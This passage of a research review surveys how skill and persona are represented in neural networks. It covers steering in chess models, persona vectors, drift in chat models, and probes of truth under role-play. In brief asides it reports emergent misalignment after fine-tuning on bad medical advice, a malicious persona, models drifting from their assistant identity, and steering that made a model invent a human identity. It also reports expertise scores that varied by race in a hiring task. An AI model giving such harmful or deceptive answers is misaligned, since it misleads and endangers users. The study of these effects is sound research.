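Here *x* is the model's activations at some layer, *x*′ is the altered version, and α sets the size of the change. A positive α should make the model play better and a negative one worse. Each version played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest level, roughly 1,300 Elo. Some games started normally and others after 20 random moves. The table shows the percentage of games won, counting each draw as half a win.

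| Model | Start of game | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers | Standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Random openings hurt the unchanged models badly. Chance alone doesn't explain this, because a random position will favour the model about as often as its opponent, which should push the results towards 50%. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. Adding the vector counteracts this low estimate of skill and restores much of the lost strength. The skill probe classed 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low skill, which supports this explanation. However, the probe had only two labels, and Karvonen had trained it on games between people,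 so it may not be reliable on positions that people never reach. The unfamiliar positions may also have made the game harder for the model in other ways.

The gains are better evidence than the losses. Subtracting a large vector could make a network lose simply by damaging it, but an arbitrary change is unlikely to more than double its win rate. Karvonen checked that over 98% of moves remained legal, but not whether they resembled the moves of real weak players. On standard boards, the model had less room to improve because it was already imitating play at about the average level of its training games, 1,690 Elo.

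### One position at eleven ratings

Karvonen's experiment shows that an estimate of skill affects a model's moves, but not what happens to its other knowledge when the estimate is low. Jiao and colleagues investigated this in Maia-2. They kept the board and the network's weights the same and changed only the rating, using the same rating for both players. Maia-2 chooses a move in three stages:

1. A board encoder turns the position into a set of features, without any information about the rating.
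2. Two transformer blocks combine these features. The rating affects which features they pay attention to.
3. An output layer, the same one for every rating, gives each possible move a score.

Suppose a bishop attacks an undefended rook. The model pushes a pawn on the other side of the board and loses the rook when the rating is below 1,100, but moves the rook to safety when the rating is 1,700. Jiao and colleagues used such cases to test their two explanations for a novice's mistakes. The first, skill-dependent encoding, is that the network represents the threat less reliably at the low rating. The second, skill-dependent externalization, is that the network represents the threat equally well at both ratings but uses that information differently when it chooses a move.

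The researchers collected 1.15 million positions like this one. In each, Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating, switched to the engine's best move at some higher rating, and chose that move at every rating above it. A blunder was a move that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

They also wrote rules that detect 172 concepts on any board. Of these rules, 128 check whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others detect forks, pins, bishop pairs, a queen that can be captured, and a king with at least five neighbouring squares under attack. In 93.6% of the positions, the low-rated move failed to deal with at least one concept that the high-rated move handled correctly.

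Probes for these concepts did not become less accurate as the rating fell, contrary to the first hypothesis. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 ratings was only 0.57 percentage points.

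Training a separate probe for each rating could hide a change in how the network stores a concept, because each probe adapts to its own rating. The researchers therefore applied probes trained at one rating to activations from another. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. The activations shift slightly with the rating, but the information stays in nearly the same form.

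### Getting better moves from the weak player

If the weak player still has the information, a small change to the network should be enough to improve its moves. Jiao and colleagues tried two such changes. In the first, they retrained only the output layer, which contains 8.2% of the model's parameters, to choose the best move at every rating. They made a separate version for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. In the second, they left the weights unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each concept, then strengthened those features while the model chose its move. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

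The table shows how often each version found the best move in positions held out of training.

| Rating | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1,200–1,399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1,400–1,599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1,600–1,799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,800–1,999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

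Retraining nearly removed the difference between ratings. At ratings where the unchanged model got a position wrong, retraining also cut the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%. Strengthening the concept features had a smaller effect, which random features did not reproduce. It raised the accuracy of the concept probes by only 0.86 points on average, so the better moves did not come from making the concepts much easier for the probes to detect.

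### Recovering a skill or teaching it

Retraining shows the output layer thousands of correct answers, so it might have taught the weak player to play better instead of revealing what it could already do. Jiao and colleagues reply that the output layer only takes weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can't compute anything complicated that the earlier layers missed. They also retrained the layer on activations from the highest rating alone and tested it on the lower ones. It still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band.

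Neither reply rules out that the layers learned a shortcut. The researchers trained each output layer only on positions where its concept was present and the best move dealt with it. A layer trained on threats to a piece on one square could do well by favouring moves that rescue that piece, without weighing anything else. Such a layer would do badly in positions with different threats. The retrained layers did worse than the unchanged model on positions chosen for other concepts, in every band except the lowest. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer recovers the use of one particular concept, but a shortcut would produce the same pattern. They could distinguish the two explanations by testing the layers in positions where a threat exists but the best move is to ignore it.

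This objection doesn't undermine the claim about encoding, because even a shortcut would need the threat to be readable from the weak player's activations. But it does affect the meaning of the 82.8%, which measures how well the model can do once someone has determined which kind of threat matters and trained a layer to respond to it. Noticing which of a position's many features matter is a large part of chess skill, and the weak player didn't have to do that here.

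The feature experiment has a similar limitation. The researchers knew which concept was relevant to each position, and they chose the number of features and the strength that produced the best move most often on training positions. But they added no new weights to the network, so the improvement to 42.7% is harder to attribute to teaching.

### When a readable concept counts as knowledge

A probe can find information that a network never uses. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson measured how often this matters in chess. They trained versions of Stockfish's network, each on data with every position containing a certain concept removed. They measured the concept's importance by how much Elo that version lost over 9,000 games against the normal one. Removing positions where only one side had a pair of bishops lowered Elo by 21.7 points,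 compared with 10.0 for a pair of knights. Yet probes detected the two concepts in the normal network almost equally well. Across six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the concept's importance was 0.69, which is only moderate for so few cases.

Probe accuracy can even fall in the layers that contribute most to a network's play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* describes a grandmaster-strength model in which probes detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. High probe accuracy at every rating in Maia-2 therefore doesn't show that the simulated weak player relies on the concepts. The feature experiment is more informative about reliance, since strengthening a concept's features changed the move.

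The design of Maia-2 also makes stable encoding less surprising. The board encoder never receives the rating, and each transformer block adds its results to its input features instead of replacing them, so what the encoder computes about attackers and defenders will tend to remain at any rating. The first hypothesis was more likely to hold for concepts that the network computes later.

In their original Maia-2 paper, Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position and its bonuses and penalties for piece placement. These probes became more accurate as the rating rose. The accuracy of probes for simpler facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the queen, did not vary with the rating. Both of these facts are among the 172 concepts in the later study, and the two studies agree on them, which is some evidence that the later study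 is right about such facts. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* also reports that many concepts become easier to read as the simulated skill increases, although differences between the networks it studied may account for some of that.

Maia-2 uses the same output layer for all ratings, so the activations feeding into that layer must differ whenever the chosen move changes with the rating. The concept probes missed most of this difference because they test for facts about the board, such as "the rook is under attack", not judgements such as "saving the rook matters more than pushing the pawn". If such judgements count as knowledge, the weak player does have less knowledge available. The distinction between knowing something and using it therefore depends on which concepts the researchers chose to test.

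Maia-3 offers a view of what else the rating changes. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes an experiment on its 128 attention heads, the components that move information between squares. The researcher, David Litman, removed one head at a time and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

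average depth = Σ (layer × effect of removal) / Σ (effect of removal)

For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper in an eight-layer network as the rating rose from 700 to 2,500. For forks by other pieces, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. The effect also appeared for blunders, which the model became less likely to play, so growing confidence in good moves does not fully explain it.

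One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest. At least one of them seems to detect squares from which a knight could attack two valuable pieces. The early head fits the idea that basic knowledge stays in place. The deeper heads fit either hypothesis, since at high ratings they might make more use of the same information or compute something that the network barely computes at low ones. Litman did not train probes that could distinguish these possibilities.

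### What the choice of positions leaves out

Tang and colleagues found that in about 22% of positions, Maia-2 switches from a worse move to the best one as the rating rises, and then keeps choosing it. Jiao and colleagues used only positions that pass a similar test, and kept the roughly half of those in which the weakest player blunders. This is a sensible way to study what the rating changes, but the results may not hold for positions where the rating matters less.

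Maia-2 finds the best move in every chosen position when set to its highest rating, so the network can solve these positions, and its output layer can already produce the answer from the activations at that rating. The selection leaves out positions that the model gets wrong at every rating, where the network is most likely to lack the knowledge altogether. The results explain some of the mistakes Maia-2 makes when simulating a weak player, but they don't show what share of all those mistakes have the same cause.

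The choice of positions also exaggerates the improvement. The lowest band in the table combines two settings, below 1,100 and 1,100 to 1,199. At the lower setting, the unchanged model scores zero because the researchers kept only positions that it got wrong. Almost any change to the model can raise a score of zero, which may be why even random features helped slightly. The fair measure of the concept features is their lead of about 26 points over the random ones, not the full rise from 14.4%.

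### A rating input and a role prompt

Jiao and colleagues do not claim that a chat model told to act as a beginner also keeps its knowledge and uses it differently. There are several reasons to be cautious about that conclusion.

A rating in Maia-2 is defined by the games of real players. The model was trained to predict moves by players in each rating band, over billions of positions, and researchers can check its moves against other games by players in the same band. The prompt "You are a beginner at chess" isn't tied to any such record, so a chat model has to infer what kind of beginner is meant. Its post-training has also mostly rewarded correct answers. If its answers don't change with the prompt, as often happened with simulated pupils, there is no change in skill for probes to explain.

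The rating also serves only to set the level of play. Maia-2 has no default assistant persona to drift back to and no competing instructions to balance. It chooses a move in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning, so it cannot catch and correct a beginner's mistake, as OpenAI's o1 did when simulating a weak pupil. A role prompt is part of a chat model's input text, so it can affect how the model processes the question from the start, whereas Maia-2 uses the rating only after its encoder has processed the board.

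Finally, the 172 concepts are facts about a position the model is given as input. They are more like the secrets Zhang put in the prompt than the dates, prices and scientific facts a language model has to recall from training. A role might change what a model recalls without affecting how it reads its input.

Karvonen's models are closer to a chat model in that they infer skill from text instead of receiving it as a number. They have no role prompt or post-training, but they would allow a useful intermediate test. Researchers could subtract the skill vector and check whether probes can still decode the board state as accurately when the model plays worse.

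## How personas and expertise are represented inside chat models

Researchers have also looked for traces of role prompts in the activations of chat models. If the prompt "You are a beginner at algebra" creates a stable internal state, the prompt should produce much the same pattern of activations each time, and other roles should produce different patterns. The pattern should also persist as the conversation goes on, and changing it should change how the model behaves.

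A role could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the word "beginner" might produce the same activation pattern every time without affecting any answers, or it might affect only the first few answers.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues mapped a wide range of roles in three open-weight chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The roles included analysts, teenagers, ghosts and hives. The researchers worked in four steps:

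1. Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role, using five different role prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The questions invited different answers from different characters, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work.
2. Another model judged whether each answer adopted the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers discarded the answers that did not adopt it.
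3. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the words of the remaining answers. The result is a role vector. A role could have one vector for full adoption and another for partial adoption, so each model had between 377 and 463.
4. They used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the vectors differed.

Each role vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the points vary most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these lines, called components, explained 70% of the variation between roles, so hundreds of characters differ mainly in a small number of ways. The same components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects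 the replies' topics and sentence structure.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers, analysts and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end, but it had a middling position on the other components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis:

*a* = average activations of the default assistant − average of the vectors for fully adopted roles

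Professional roles lie close to the default assistant, which fits the finding that expert labels rarely improve accuracy. However, the 240 questions brought out attitudes and manner rather than technical knowledge, so the analyst role and the assistant may be close because both write calm, organised prose.

Some of this structure appears to come from pre-training. Lu and colleagues ran answers from Gemma's chat model through its base model and found almost identical components. This shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it processes the chat model's text, but not that it would produce them in the same way.

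### Amateurs, teenagers and hives

The second component looks more promising as a scale of expertise, because "amateur" is near one end of it in every model. The table lists the five roles closest to each end.

| Model | End that includes "amateur" | Opposite end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Chef, bartender, playwright, amateur, podcaster | Synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist, ambassador, summarizer |
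| Qwen 3 32B | Procrastinator, amateur, teenager, improviser, influencer | Swarm, hive, egregore, crystalline, purist |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Teenager, amateur, fool, comedian, procrastinator | Avatar, egregore, swarm, hive, synthesizer |

In Qwen and Llama, the end of the second component opposite amateurs mostly contains collective beings, such as an egregore (a spirit formed from a group's shared thoughts), rather than the experts that a clean expertise scale would put there. Lu and colleagues loosely interpret the component as running from collective to individual in these two models, and interpret it as running from informal to systematic in Gemma. Gemma's amateur is next to a chef and a bartender, who are skilled but informal. "Teenager" is not among the extreme roles on Gemma's second component but appears on the third, in the same group as "teacher" and "tutor".

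The roles also differ in age, occupation and manner as well as skill, so the analysis can't isolate skill. A better test would compare a trainee, a qualified worker and a leading specialist within each of many fields. If expertise has its own direction, the three roles should fall in the same order along it in every field.

### Whether a role produces the same pattern each time

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, tested recurrence more directly with six occupational roles in two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, they subtracted the activations for the default assistant's answer from those for the role's answer, which removes much of the effect of the subject matter. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times for each role.

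The researchers compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Vectors for the same role had an average similarity of about 0.90 to 0.98 across runs, even though the models' answers varied randomly. Similar roles still had distinct vectors, with those for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 degrees apart in Llama.

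The pattern also generally held for questions outside the role's field, so it reflected more than their subject. In Qwen, vectors built for the same role from questions inside and outside its field had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.37 for vectors from different roles. The main exception was the cashier in Llama. At one setting, the vectors from questions outside the cashier's field matched the right role in only 10% of runs.

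This is good evidence of recurrence, but only under favourable conditions. Every run used the same questions, and the vectors included only answers that a judge had scored as showing the role. A role prompt that often failed could still produce a consistent vector from the answers where it worked.

The Assistant Axis of a single model can differ considerably between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Two English extractions had a similarity of 0.969, but the similarity between the English axis and those of other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation does not explain most of the gap. Languages with more text on the web tended to be closer to English, though Chinese was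 an exception. The researchers used machine translations that no person had checked, which may have increased some of the differences.

### Drift away from the assistant

To study persistence, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three chat models, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The default assistant stayed close to its usual position on the axis during coding and writing help, but moved much further away when a user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI.

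The model stayed close to its assistant persona when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. It drifted most often after users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experience, revealed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice.

The content of a user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on earlier turns, though earlier turns still matter indirectly because they influence what the user writes next.

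Coding may do less to keep models in their assistant persona when sessions are longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift among 23 models from 10 organisations in coding sessions that could run to thousands of steps. The drift mostly affected tone and how the models described their identity. Some models drifted almost immediately, others took tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably reverse the drift.

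### How long an assigned role lasts

A model can also drift out of a role assigned by a prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that as the conversation grows, the prompt makes up less of the text and has less influence on each new reply.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found a slower decline over 30 turns. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for staying in a prompted role fell from 2.37 in the first five turns to 2.19 in the last five for Qwen, and from 2.44 to 2.11 for Llama. Combining the prompt with a role vector added to Qwen's activations raised the early score to 2.62, but the score then fell faster and ended at about the same level as with the prompt alone.

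A role can depend heavily on the prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had stopped sending the description of Paul after the first turn, although the model could still see the conversation. When Fraile Navarro recreated the fault in sessions with automated status checks, it occurred in 37 of 40 sessions without the description and in none of the 20 where the software sent it every turn.

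Even without the description, the agent remained Paul in all 20 tests after a lively exchange with a person, but a single automated check caused it to fail in all ten tests of that condition. Ordinary conversation could also hide the loss of the role. Of 18 agents without the description that seemed to have recovered after a user corrected them, only one still identified as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 that had kept the description. The experiments covered one model and one character, and they measured behaviour, not activations.

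In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) looked inside Qwen 3 32B for a mechanism behind its persona. They gave the model a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. A language model stores some of the results of processing earlier words in a cache and uses them when it writes new ones. Beckmann and Butlin shifted the stored activations for the model's own past replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. The model then called itself a language model all ten times.

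This preliminary experiment suggests that a persona persists partly because the model reads traces of the character it has been playing. That could help explain why a lively conversation sustained the Paul persona and why the persona was so easily lost once the software stopped renewing it.

### What changes when researchers push on a role

Lu and colleagues steered the models along the Assistant Axis to test causation. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually play while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen played an economist and was asked where it came from, it named Alibaba, its developer. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical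 prose.

The axis therefore affects how completely a model takes on a character. But the researchers did not test whether the model was any better at debugging as Alex Carter, and an invented career is not evidence that it was.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found a smaller effect for particular occupations. With no role prompt, Qwen's answers fully expressed the intended role 9.3% of the time, and adding the role's vector raised this to 32.0%. A random vector of the same size made no clear difference. The role vector at best matched an ordinary role prompt, and it did much worse on questions from the role's own field.

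In Llama, the vectors recurred almost as reliably but gave researchers little control over the model. Steering raised the success rate by seven percentage points at one setting and made no clear difference at two others. A vector for writing in French also failed in Llama, although it worked in Qwen, so the problem wasn't specific to roles. A different way of building or adding the vectors might work better.

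Role vectors can raise a model's test scores, but the gain may not come from added expertise. In an earlier study, *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) built vectors for 29 occupations and measured their effect on multiple-choice questions. The mathematician vector raised Qwen-7B's mathematics score from 24% to about 30%, but the electronics technician vector raised it by just as much, and the geneticist and chemist vectors by nearly as much.

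The starting score was also close to chance, and the researchers used the test questions themselves to choose the best layer and position for each vector. Across seven models, they had another model interpret the directions that improved scores in the role's field, and it recognised the intended role in only 16% of them. Most of the gains may therefore have come from a change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions rather than in its expertise.

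### Assistant features inside other roles

A role might replace the default assistant or add to it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated this using sparse autoencoders in Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model. The model replied to emotional messages as itself and in four roles: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories whose characters expressed emotions. The researchers selected features whose activity differed between these settings, then strengthened and weakened each one to see how the text changed.

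Many of the assistant's features stayed active when the model played a role. One that made the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the model answered as itself, the robot or the dog. On average, features for the assistant's typical behaviour were active in 82% of its own replies and 57% of replies in a role, but they were almost absent from the stories. Even a feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 11% to 68% of replies, depending on the role.

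The four roles became more distinct in later layers, where features for subjects and manners of speech appeared, such as teaching for the teacher and childlike language for the dog. This suggests that a role is built at least partly on top of the assistant, which would explain why a simulated novice often becomes helpful and well informed.

The comparison with stories is not entirely convincing, because only the role-play conversations had an upset user waiting for a reply. The features for comforting people and offering help might respond to that situation rather than to the assistant's presence. The feature for being a Google model is harder to explain this way.

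Danilov and colleagues also found two features that seem to separate immersed role-play from detached replies. One of them was active in 4% of the assistant's replies, 45% of the teacher's and at least 97% of those in the other three roles. Weakening it made the text read like an assistant trying to portray a character. The teacher's lower figure is further evidence that a professional role is close to the default persona. The feature sometimes became active in the assistant's replies too, most often when users expressed stress or anger. This may be related to the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations.

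### How expert the user seems

None of these experiments isolates expertise. The steering vector that Keren Fuentes and Aaron Mueller built for *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* does, but it captures how expert the user seems, not the role the model is playing. They calculated this expertise vector from invented statements in which users describe their own experience:

*e* = average activations for expert statements − average activations for novice statements

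To score a new message, they measured how far the activations at its last token, *h*, lie along this direction:

expertise score = (*h* · *e*) / ‖*e*‖

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and ‖*e*‖ is the length of the vector. Dividing by ‖*e*‖ makes the score depend on the vector's direction and not its length. As expected, a question about a profession usually scored higher when the user claimed to work in that profession than when they claimed an unrelated one.

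Fuentes and Mueller then added or subtracted the vector while models answered work-related questions. They measured readability by averaging two formulas, one based on word and sentence length and the other on sentence length and the share of uncommon words. Adding the vector made the answers harder to read and subtracting it made them easier, as one would expect if the model had changed its estimate of the reader. The result doesn't show whether the answers became more or less accurate.

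In a second experiment, the models read 111 CVs for an IT job and decided whether to hire each candidate. The table shows the percentage they hired.

| Model | Vector subtracted | Unchanged | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

The vector clearly affected the decisions, but this does not prove that the models normally rely on it. Without steering, candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Adding the vector may also make a model more favourable in general.

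Expertise scores also changed when users mentioned facts about themselves that have no bearing on competence. For example, Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to users who said they were White or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. In the hiring task, the scores differed between groups, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly.

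Testing only the output would have missed these shifts, but their size and meaning are uncertain. A note beside the results for the work-related questions reports no significant differences by race or gender, without specifying whether this applies to the scores, the reading levels or both. Different words also produce different activations, so a small change in the score may not reflect an estimate of the user's ability.

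### Whether users and roles share an expertise direction

A model might use the same expertise direction when writing for a novice as when answering as one, even though these are different tasks. No published experiment appears to have tested this, but several studies are relevant.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model represents users and assistants. The researchers had their main model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sides. The resulting vector pointed away from most of the assistant's traits, such as being cooperative and rational. They then added this vector to the model's activations while it played a struggling mathematics student. The table shows how often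 the simulated student's messages displayed four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Real students | Simulated student | With the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The vector corrected the shortage of misunderstandings, but it produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes. It also weakened the individual traits specified in some prompts. A direction for users in general mixes uncertainty, informality and disengagement, so it cannot set what a particular student knows.

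Evidence about emotions suggests that a model can represent the two speakers in a conversation separately. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate representations of the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. But an experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that a single direction can represent both speakers. When they held Qwen near the assistant's position on the Assistant Axis during its own replies, its position on the axis while reading the user's messages hardly changed. They infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading and itself while writing.

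The hiring experiment also hints at shared representations, because a vector built from first-person statements affected judgements about a third person. Researchers could test this directly by building one vector from novice users and another from novice roles, then adding each to the model's activations. If the two vectors share a direction, the novice-user vector should make the model produce a novice's errors as well as simpler explanations.

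### Whether a persona is a distinct unit

Beckmann and Butlin use research on personas to ask which part of a language model, if any, we should count as a single mind. The candidates are the model's processing of a single conversation, the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, and the machinery that produces that persona in every conversation. The last two depend on whether a persona is a real unit inside the network. A stable level of expertise would also require personas to be real units.

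They argue, first, that some directions seem to affect many kinds of behaviour at once, and that one of them may explain the malice that can follow training on insecure code. Second, a few dimensions capture most of the differences between roles, as the Assistant Axis study found. Third, this space may contain separate regions that a model tends to enter and does not easily leave. They consider the default assistant the clearest example, and a malicious character another.

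They do not think every role has such a region. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona in this sense, because the role can be a shallow layer over the assistant. The same may be true when it plays a physicist or a beginner at algebra. Danilov and colleagues' results fit this view, since much of the assistant remained active in all four roles.

The claim about regions has the weakest support. Principal component analysis will find a few main directions whether roles form separate clusters or blend smoothly into one another. The latest message also strongly influences a model's position, which counts somewhat against regions that are hard to leave. Researchers could test the claim by moving the activations in small steps from one persona to another. If the regions are separate, behaviour should change suddenly, and the model should return to its original persona after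 a small push. A gradual change with no return would suggest that the boundaries between personas are arbitrary.

Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that smooth blending would seriously weaken the idea of one persona shared across conversations. They add that persona-based views would also lose support if a model's beliefs and preferences did not depend on which persona was active. They cite some evidence that preferences do depend on the persona. In one experiment, a direction that tracked which tasks the default assistant preferred also tracked the different preferences of a malicious persona.

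Even if personas occupied separate regions, that would not prove that each is a separate mind. Beckmann and Butlin compare a change of persona to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. People usually regard him as the same person after the accident, partly because he kept his memories. A model that changes persona partway through a conversation can also still access what it processed before the change.

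## Whether a model in a role still represents what it knows

When a model playing Charles Darwin denies any knowledge of DNA, the role may have changed only what the model says, or also whether the network represents statements about DNA as true. Three studies from 2026 used linear probes to look for such internal changes, and their results seem to conflict. In one, playing a historical figure left the model's representation of truth almost unchanged, while in the other two, representations of facts and preferences changed to match the role.

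### Falsehoods that Darwin would have believed

Sturgeon and colleagues had a language model write 120 "believed falsehoods" for each of their 15 historical personas. These are claims now known to be false that the person would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. The researchers paired these with 120 "rejected falsehoods", false claims on similar topics that the person would have known to be wrong. Both sets are false, so if a role moves them apart inside the network, a difference in truth can't be the reason.

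The researchers trained the truth probe on ordinary statements, without any role or chat formatting. To test a historical statement, they put it in a user's message to the model and applied the probe to the activations at the statement's last token. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Raw scores from different models are not comparable, so they rescaled them:

calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

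An ordinary false statement therefore scores about 0 and an ordinary true one about 1. If false statements had an average raw score of −2 and true ones an average of 3, a claim with a raw score of −0.5 would have a calibrated score of 0.3. Fine-tuning can change how a network represents truth, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model but kept the original probe for prompts and examples.

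### Ordinary fine-tuning and character training

Character training involved more than ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers. The researchers wrote a short "constitution" describing the person's voice and worldview, and another model wrote replies that followed it. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen to prefer those replies to the two models' own out-of-character ones, then fine-tuned both models on self-descriptions written in character.

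For comparison, they trained other copies on bad medical advice. Like training on insecure code, this can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The Llama copy gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended test questions.

Two further tests measured how committed each model was to a false claim. In one, the researchers presented the claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on whether the claim was true. The table shows the results, with Llama's in the last two columns.

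| Training | Shift towards "true", Llama | Shift towards "true", Qwen | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 0.089 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama spoke like the historical figure but usually gave up the figure's false beliefs when challenged. It often stayed in character as it did so, so it had not simply reverted to the default assistant. It defended 64.9% of true claims that the figure would have accepted, so it did not give in to every challenge.

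The fine-tuning data makes the small shift less surprising. All 15 personas answered the same 300 questions, including "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" Answers to such questions teach a model the persona's manner and biography, but few of the period's scientific errors. Character training may have had more effect partly because the constitution described a worldview directly.

Character training also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Its probe scores for truths that the person's era rejected also fell, but only with the retrained probe.

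The three shifts in the table are not strictly comparable. The 0.124 for character training appears elsewhere in the paper as a difference between believed and rejected falsehoods, measured at layer 30. At layer 56 that difference was 0.201, while for ordinary fine-tuning it was close to zero. Character training therefore still had the larger effect, but the ratio of 0.124 to 0.05 means little.

The bad-advice models were tested on a different set of statements. The shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the leaders responsible, and many of these claims also express a moral judgement. The 56% and 82% are averages over 13 categories, including plain facts. These models defended false claims of every kind, although on Llama the scores for plain factual falsehoods barely changed. A model's defence of a particular claim is therefore weak evidence that its belief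 about that claim changed.

The amount of training does not explain the difference. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 in-character examples of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the medical data, believed falsehoods shifted by 0.17 and the model defended only 3.3% of them. With the bad medical advice, the figures were 0.44 and 45.8%.

### How a prompt separates the two kinds of falsehood

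Prompts seem at first to have a large effect. The researchers measured how much each score changed when they added the role, then compared the two kinds of falsehood:

gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

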